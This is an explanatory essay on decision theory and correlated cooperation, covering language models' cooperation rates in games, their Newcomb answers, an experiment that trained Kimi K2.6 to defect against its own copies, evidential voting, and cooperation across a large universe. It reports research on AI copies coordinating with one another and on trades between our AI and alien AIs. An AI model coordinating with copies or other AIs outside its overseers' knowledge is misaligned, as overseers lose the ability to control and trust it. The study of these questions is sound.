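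Models also differ greatly in how often they cooperate when nobody mentions similarity. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, mostly in repeated games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and the model's developer was the best predictor. Because the players met repeatedly, they had ordinary causal reasons to cooperate. In the tenth and final round, when retaliation was no longer possible, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro never did. Gemini's earlier cooperation therefore looks like a response to the rounds still to come. Claude's final-round cooperation could come from a general habit of cooperating, without any belief about its partner.

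Affonso's results also suggest that successive versions of a model can be poor replicas of each other. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. An agent that knew only that its opponent came from the same developer would have little reason to expect it to behave the same way.

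### What models say is rational

Models agree more than philosophers do when asked directly about Newcomb's problem. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a 2025 essay, reports that all nine models tested chose to take one box rather than two, although one had to be pressed for an answer. In an informal poll in early 2026, seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all chose one box too.

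The 2025 essay also mentions pilot results in which models were less willing to cooperate with a twin than to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The essay treats this as a possible sign of shallow reasoning, since the two problems have a similar structure. But a model could answer them differently without being inconsistent, because taking one box for Newcomb's usual sums requires a much weaker link than cooperating does with payoffs like Ruth's. The predictor is also assumed to be reliable in the standard version of Newcomb's problem, while a copy that samples its answers may not be.

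A follow-up question in the 2026 poll suggests more clearly that some answers don't come from calculation. It replaced the million dollars with $1,001. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box is then worth about $991 on average, and taking both about $1,010. Causal, evidential and functional decision theory all recommend taking both. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, but the others didn't. Grok did the same calculation as DeepSeek, got similar figures and still chose one box.

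The poll also included a version of the chewing-gum problem, in which a genetic condition causes both smoking and cancer. Six of the seven models answered, and all six answers were to smoke. Functional decision theory recommends smoking and taking one box, but an evidential decision theorist who accepts the tickle defence would give the same two answers.

Researchers have studied models' views more systematically with a set of questions now called DTBench, which Oesterheld and colleagues first published in 2024. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, DTBench has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and 130 about which recommendations a model agrees with. In the original study, models that answered more of the first kind correctly were more likely to favour evidential decision theory on the second.

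Current models get nearly all the questions with correct answers right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scores 98 per cent, where guessing would score 40. A model that scores this well and favours one theory is therefore unlikely to have misunderstood the others. More recent results also show that ability and attitude are still correlated, at .97 among Anthropic's models and .55 among OpenAI's.

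Stronger models may reject causal decision theory because they have absorbed more writing that opposes it, rather than because better reasoners discover that it is wrong. The forum LessWrong has produced a great deal of writing on the subject, and in a 2013 survey of its users, 63 per cent favoured one box and 7 per cent favoured two. Models can also learn from text that other models have written, so agreement between companies' models isn't independent confirmation.

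Models' stated views also depend on the prompt. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as the correct theory in 100 out of 100 answers. But in another test, Claude Fable took both boxes by default and one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think. Stated views are also an imperfect guide to how a model acts. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes earlier research in which leading models were fairly coherent but sometimes acted against their stated beliefs.

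### Training a model against its copies

A 2026 experiment on Kimi K2.6, one of the models that cooperated at high similarity, shows that training can change both a model's actions and its statements. The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a dilemma between the model and another copy with the same weights and prompt. In one, two market vendors each decided whether to hold their price or slash it. In another, each copy wrote a haiku, and the points depended on whether the poems mentioned a river. Half the prompts used the payoffs of 1, 0, 2 and −1 described above, and the other half raised the lone defector's payoff to 10. None contained words such as "prisoner" or "twin", but Kimi still reliably recognised the kind of problem.

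The researchers trained Kimi with reinforcement learning. At each step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. Each answer's score was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15, and training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the answers to a prompt cooperate. With the lower payoffs, a cooperating answer earns about 0.8 points on average and a defecting one about 1.8. Training makes defection more likely because defecting answers score above the group's average of about 0.9. This remains true however many answers cooperate, as long as at least one defects, even though the average falls from 1 point towards zero as defection spreads.

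This scoring compares answers as a causal decision theorist would, because every answer faces almost the same set of opponents. It leaves out the extra cooperation a model would meet if it were more inclined to cooperate. In 2021, Bell and colleagues proved a related result about learners that estimate the value of each action. If such a learner explores enough, and its rewards depend on its general policy as well as its particular action, it can settle only on policies characteristic of causal decision theory.

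In the sample answers to the vendor prompt, Kimi held its price at training steps 1 and 35, reasoning that its copy would do the same. At step 70, the end of training, it still noted that the copy would reason identically, but concluded that both would slash their prices because slashing was the dominant choice.

Kimi's opinions changed too. When the researchers asked for its favourite decision theory 1,000 times, it named causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before. When they asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, it answered yes 18 times out of 20, up from none. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and only 2 moved the other way. Only 3 of those 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, so the change had spread well beyond the games in training. On questions that have correct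 answers, Kimi still scored almost 90 per cent, which suggests it still understood the theories.

The change shows that a model's support for a decision theory may be weak evidence of the theory's merits. During training, Kimi received rewards for defecting but encountered no new argument for causal decision theory. If rewards can shift a model's opinions this way, some unnoticed part of ordinary training might have shifted other models' opinions in the opposite direction.

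The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They trained a single model on games designed to make the effect easy to produce, and they think it very unlikely that a company would train a model on anything so close to a twin prisoner's dilemma. Training on more varied tasks involving several agents could push a model towards causal reasoning much less strongly, but a company could also do far more of that training. Later training might also reverse the change.

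As a possible defence, the researchers suggest having a model choose the policy it would want all its copies to follow. With the lower payoffs, such a model would always cooperate, so training would have no defections to reward. This wouldn't work if a lone defector got 4 points, because the best shared policy would then be to cooperate only 75 per cent of the time. Training would reward the defections, and the model would gradually defect more. To prevent this, the researchers propose giving the model an outside source of random numbers, so that it can follow the 75 per cent policy without randomising internally.

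## Can a weak correlation matter if enough agents share it?

One person's choice is usually weak evidence of what a given stranger will do. But if it is weak evidence about very many people, the expected number of extra cooperators can still be large, because it equals the number of people multiplied by the average Δ. Philosophers have used this idea to justify voting, and more recently to argue for cooperating with civilisations we will never meet.

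### Voting with like-minded people

*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* cites an estimate that an American voter in a closely contested state has about a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election. That chance may be enough to justify voting for a causal decision theorist who cares about the whole country. If the better candidate would bring benefits worth $100 to each of 300 million people, the vote is worth $3,000 on average. The argument fails where one candidate is far ahead. In 2020, The Economist gave Joe Biden a better than 99 per cent chance of winning New Jersey, so a vote there had almost no chance of changing the result.

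Leslie, writing as a Democrat, argues that a vote can matter even if it is only weakly correlated with other people's votes. He first imagines a deterministic universe in which other Democrats are exactly like him in everything that affects whether they vote, so they all vote if he does and stay in bed if he does. Real Democrats are much less alike, but he thinks his voting would almost certainly quasi-cause ten, a hundred or a thousand others to vote, because even a very slight tendency to act as he does adds up across several million people.

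Ahmed also argues, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, that evidential decision theory can justify voting in a national election. Yet Oesterheld lists him among those who think such reasoning is rarely relevant in dealings between people. The views are compatible because few everyday decisions involve millions of people making the same choice at once. The political scientist Robert Grafstein used the idea to explain why people vote. His *An evidential decision theory of turnout* (1991) assumes that each voter treats her own decision as a sign of what her political group will do, and derives turnout levels similar to real ones.

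Suppose a million people support Vera's candidate and the opponent is sure to get 500,000 votes. Vera thinks turnout on her side is equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 55 per cent, and she considers herself a typical supporter. Her vote has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the election. But by the formula for an uncertain cooperation rate, Δ is about .0033, so she should expect about 3,300 more of her fellow supporters to vote if she votes than if she doesn't. Her candidate's chance of winning is 52.5 per cent if she votes and 47.5 per cent if she stays at home.

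If voting costs Vera $20 worth of time, causal decision theory recommends it only if victory is worth more than $2 million to her, while under evidential decision theory $400 is enough. The table shows how these amounts change when she learns more about turnout.

| Possible turnout on Vera's side | Chance that her vote decides | Rise in the chance of victory, given that she votes | Victory must be worth (causal) | Victory must be worth (evidential) |
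|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 55% | 1 in 100,000 | 5 points | $2,000,000 | $400 |
| 49.5 to 50.5% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 points | $200,000 | about $4,000 |
| 55 to 65% | 0 | 0 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

### What polls and past turnout reveal

A real voter can learn far more about other people from opinion polls and earlier election results than from her own decision. In the second row of the table, a poll showing that the race is close makes Vera's vote ten times more likely to be decisive but only a tenth as informative about the result. In the third row, a poll has removed all doubt about who will win, and she has no reason to vote under either theory.

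*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* offers two replies. The first is that the result in several American states is usually uncertain even when the voter's own state is safe. A vote in New Jersey can therefore be evidence of how like-minded people vote in states that could go either way. This is a good answer, but it works only if the vote is still evidence after accounting for everything the voter already knows about those states.

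The second reply is that information about other people can reveal a correlation as well as remove one. For example, a voter might discover that she has backed the winner in every past election. But this record has the same weakness as a high match rate. It includes no elections in which she stayed at home, so it can't show that her candidates would have done worse if she had.

The same paper supports its case with research showing that people in the same demographic group tend to vote alike. This evidence is also weaker than it seems, because a voter knows her own age, education and neighbourhood before she decides, so she can already predict how people like her will vote. Like the Egyptian player who knows her country's rate of cooperation, she learns something from her own choice only if it improves on that prediction. Someone who has voted in every election for thirty years will learn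 very little from voting again.

A voter's decision can also correlate with turnout on the other side. Leslie concedes that if he struggles out of bed to vote, thousands of Republicans like him will do the same. But he expects other Democrats to resemble him more than Republicans do, so his voting should still favour his party. In Vera's case, suppose the opponent also has a million potential supporters whose turnout is uncertain. If her voting means that 3,300 more people will turn out on her side and 3,000 more on the other, her candidate gains only 300 votes. If turnout rises equally on both sides, as it might with an exciting campaign or fine weather, her candidate gains only her own vote.

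In unusual cases, the evidential argument can even support voting for the worse candidate. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* gives the example of an undecided voter who chooses almost at random but finds that she always picks the loser. According to the paper, she should vote for the candidate she wants to lose. Most voters could not be in her position, because negative correlation within a group can only go so far.

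Logical decision theory, the family that includes functional decision theory, can also favour voting, but only through shared reasoning. According to *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, voting may still be irrational under this approach if the election won't be close or if too few people vote for similar reasons. Someone who votes because of an argument about correlated decisions may share her reasons with only a few thousand people, even if millions support the same candidate.

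### Why the effect may be small in ordinary life

Leslie thinks this kind of reasoning applies to many everyday situations. Oesterheld accepts the argument for cooperating with similar players but thinks its conditions are seldom met on Earth.

His first reason is that too few people are involved. If a choice makes each of 20 colleagues 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, the expected gain is a fifth of one additional cooperator. The direct effects of the choice will usually matter more. People also tend to know a lot about their colleagues already, so they learn less about them from their own choices.

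Another reason is that people rarely play a prisoner's dilemma just once with someone they know to be very like them. They usually meet again, and the chance that the other person will return the favor gives them an ordinary causal reason to cooperate. Oesterheld concludes that sufficiently intelligent people can cooperate extensively without considering whether their choices are correlated.

He also appeals to evolution. Hamilton's rule implies that cooperation can spread among creatures that often meet others like themselves. This is somewhat true of people, because children inherit their parents' genes and learn from them. If reasoning about correlated choices had been very useful to our ancestors, we might expect it to come naturally to us, yet most people don't seem to reason this way. This is the weakest of his reasons because, as he notes, creatures could evolve a fixed tendency to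 help those who resemble them, which would bring similar benefits without any reasoning about evidence.

These considerations apply less to a national election than to most other decisions, because millions of people take part, the ballot is secret, and nobody can reward a stranger for turning out. The main weakness of the evidential case there is that voters already know a lot.

### From an electorate to a universe

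A very large universe could contain far more agents than any electorate, and there would be no polls of them. *The strange philosophy that convinced me to vote* suggests that if the universe is infinite, beings effectively identical to a voter exist somewhere, and her choice is evidence of theirs. Oesterheld's 2017 proposal is more ambitious because it concerns beings who want different things. He called it "multiverse-wide superrationality", and later writers call it "evidential cooperation in large worlds".

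He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or help create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth nothing to her but 100 units to people elsewhere who value such things. Far away, an art lover has the opposite choice. Her world has plenty of interesting things but also a great deal of suffering, which she could relieve while giving up little that she values. Neither can ever observe or affect the other. But if they reason alike, each can treat her own generosity as evidence that the other will be generous too.

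Most agents may never have thought about any of this, so Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 per cent of them make decisions that have no connection with ours. If a billion agents remain, which implies ten trillion in all, and our cooperating makes each of the billion 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should expect ten million more cooperators. Some of the benefits we provide will go to agents who do nothing in return, but we still gain from those who cooperate.

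A small effect on each of a billion agents makes it very likely that some will respond, provided that their decisions are mostly independent of one another. Oesterheld uses a box of a million balls to explain why this differs from betting on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. If each ball independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls.

The comparison leaves out doubt about whether any link exists. Suppose we think there is a 1 per cent chance that all billion agents decide exactly as we do, and a 99 per cent chance that their choices are unconnected to ours. The expected number of extra cooperators is still ten million, but there is a 99 per cent chance that our cooperation is no evidence of anyone else's. Someone who distrusts long shots could accept Oesterheld's version of the bet and refuse this one.

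Bostrom had mentioned a similar possibility three years earlier in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), where he looks for a fallback in case humanity fails to give a superintelligent AI the values it intends. We could make the AI want something that alien AIs can supply using few resources, such as a particular small data file in every region the size of the observable universe. Alien AIs might then provide the files in return for some influence over what ours does. Bostrom suggests that allowing this influence might be a nice thing to do for its own sake, and hopes that other civilisations building AIs would do the same. He adds that our cooperating might perhaps make it more likely that they would.

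Bostrom makes the remark about probability in passing and doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The effect requires only a correlation between civilisations that face a similar decision, whereas the trade he describes requires AIs that can predict each other well enough to reward a partner who keeps its side of the bargain.

### What the argument assumes

The first assumption is that there are enough agents. Oesterheld quotes the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who describes an infinite universe as the simplest and most popular model, and mentions several other theories that would also imply a vast number of civilisations. We don't need to be sure of any of these theories. If there is a 50% chance that the universe is large, our choice matters so much more in that case that we should usually act as if it is. However, someone who cares about average welfare may have reason to act as if the universe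 is small, because one civilisation would then have more influence on the average.

If there are infinitely many agents, the universe may contain infinite value whatever we do, and then adding up the consequences won't show which act is better. Oesterheld expects a solution to this problem to preserve most of his conclusions, but he doesn't offer one.

Both sides must also care about what happens in places they will never see, and we must be able to work out something of what distant agents want and provide it here. Finnveden (2023), in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes the values the argument depends on as those for which an act's effects on distant regions would outweigh its local effects if the distant effects were large enough. A person who wants only to look after her own family has no reason to take part, and distant agents cannot help her family in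 return.

Finally, the other agents must reason in a relevantly similar way, and must accept that a correlation without causation can be a reason to act. A causal decision theorist rejects the second condition, though Oesterheld identifies one case where she could partly cooperate. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches containing near-copies of each person. Committing now to cooperate in future would therefore cause her later copies to cooperate with one another. This commitment wouldn't give her a reason to cooperate with civilisations that already exist elsewhere.

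*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, points out that agents who accept the argument will still differ in knowledge, resources and how common their values are. They may follow the same general policy, such as helping other value systems when doing so takes few resources, but carry it out differently. The danger is that people will choose a policy that suits them and assume that everyone else has chosen it too. For example, someone with popular values may decide to support only projects that many value systems favour. If she chose this rule because it benefits her, people with rare values have no reason to adopt it. Dennis made the same mistake when he exempted himself from cooperating.

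### Minds unlike ours

Bostrom claims that human minds form a tight cluster among possible minds. If so, we have some reason to expect links between human choices, which supports this argument. But the claim also suggests that aliens and artificial minds may share fewer of our ways of deciding. The agents who most resemble us are the few billion we can observe and influence, while the vast numbers that Oesterheld needs may lie far outside the cluster.

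He replies that very different minds can use the same decision theory. Two agents can both follow evidential decision theory even if they have different values and estimate probabilities by different methods. Leslie makes a similar point about behaviour, that two things can be replicas of each other in one respect even if they differ in others. Two bows can shoot arrows at nearly the same speed even if their wood has a different grain, and a man and a frog will both pull back a limb pricked by a pin.

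The reply shows that distant minds could be linked to ours, but not how many are. The frog's reflex is useful to almost any animal with limbs, but a disposition to cooperate with unseen strangers because of an argument about evidence could be much rarer. Even two agents who follow evidential decision theory could reach different conclusions if they disagree about how similar they are.

The link also has to extend to agents whose values differ from ours, and here large numbers help less than they seem to. Suppose there are two equally large groups with different values. Any member of either group can give up 1 unit of what her own group values to provide b units of what the other group values. If I cooperate, I should expect more members of the other group to help mine, but I should also expect more members of my own group to make the same sacrifice. When the groups are very large, my own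 sacrifice hardly matters, and cooperating is better when

Δ(other group) × b > Δ(my group)

The size of the groups doesn't matter, because it multiplies the losses and the gains equally. In the donation game, a participant could ignore what cooperating cost the other players, because she cared only about her own money. Here, I also care about what agents who share my values lose by cooperating. If b is 100, as in Oesterheld's example, my choice must be at least 1 per cent as informative about agents with different values as about agents who share mine. If b is 2, it must be at least half as informative.

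Finnveden considers how large this ratio might be for people with different moral priorities. The argument for cooperating is nearly the same whatever a person's values, which suggests a ratio close to 1. But a person's decision may be especially informative about people who resemble her in many ways, and shared values may be one of those ways. He guesses that the ratio is at least 10 per cent. By the formula above, cooperation would then be worthwhile whenever it gives others more than ten times what the cooperator gives up.

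Finnveden would be surprised if the argument gave aliens' values more than half the weight of our own. He is even less confident about misaligned AIs, whose values are very different from those their makers intended. Their minds and the decisions they face probably differ from ours more than those of evolved aliens do. In another post, *Are our choices analogous to AI choices?*, he treats a link with AIs as less likely than a link with humans who have different values.

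When one group of agents is larger than another, its size can make up for a weaker correlation with its members. Finnveden describes someone who thinks ten times as many agents share her concern about suffering as share her idea of a good future. Even if her choices are only half as strongly correlated with the larger group's on average, taking the correlations into account still makes work on reducing suffering five times as valuable as it was before.

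DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, is more sceptical. On his model of how agents make decisions, they are plausibly much more strongly correlated with people who share their values than with people who don't. If an agent's correlation with people who have other values were only a thousandth as strong, even Oesterheld's exchange of 1 unit for 100 would be a bad deal, because for every 100 units she could expect to gain from them, she should expect people who share her values to give up 1,000.
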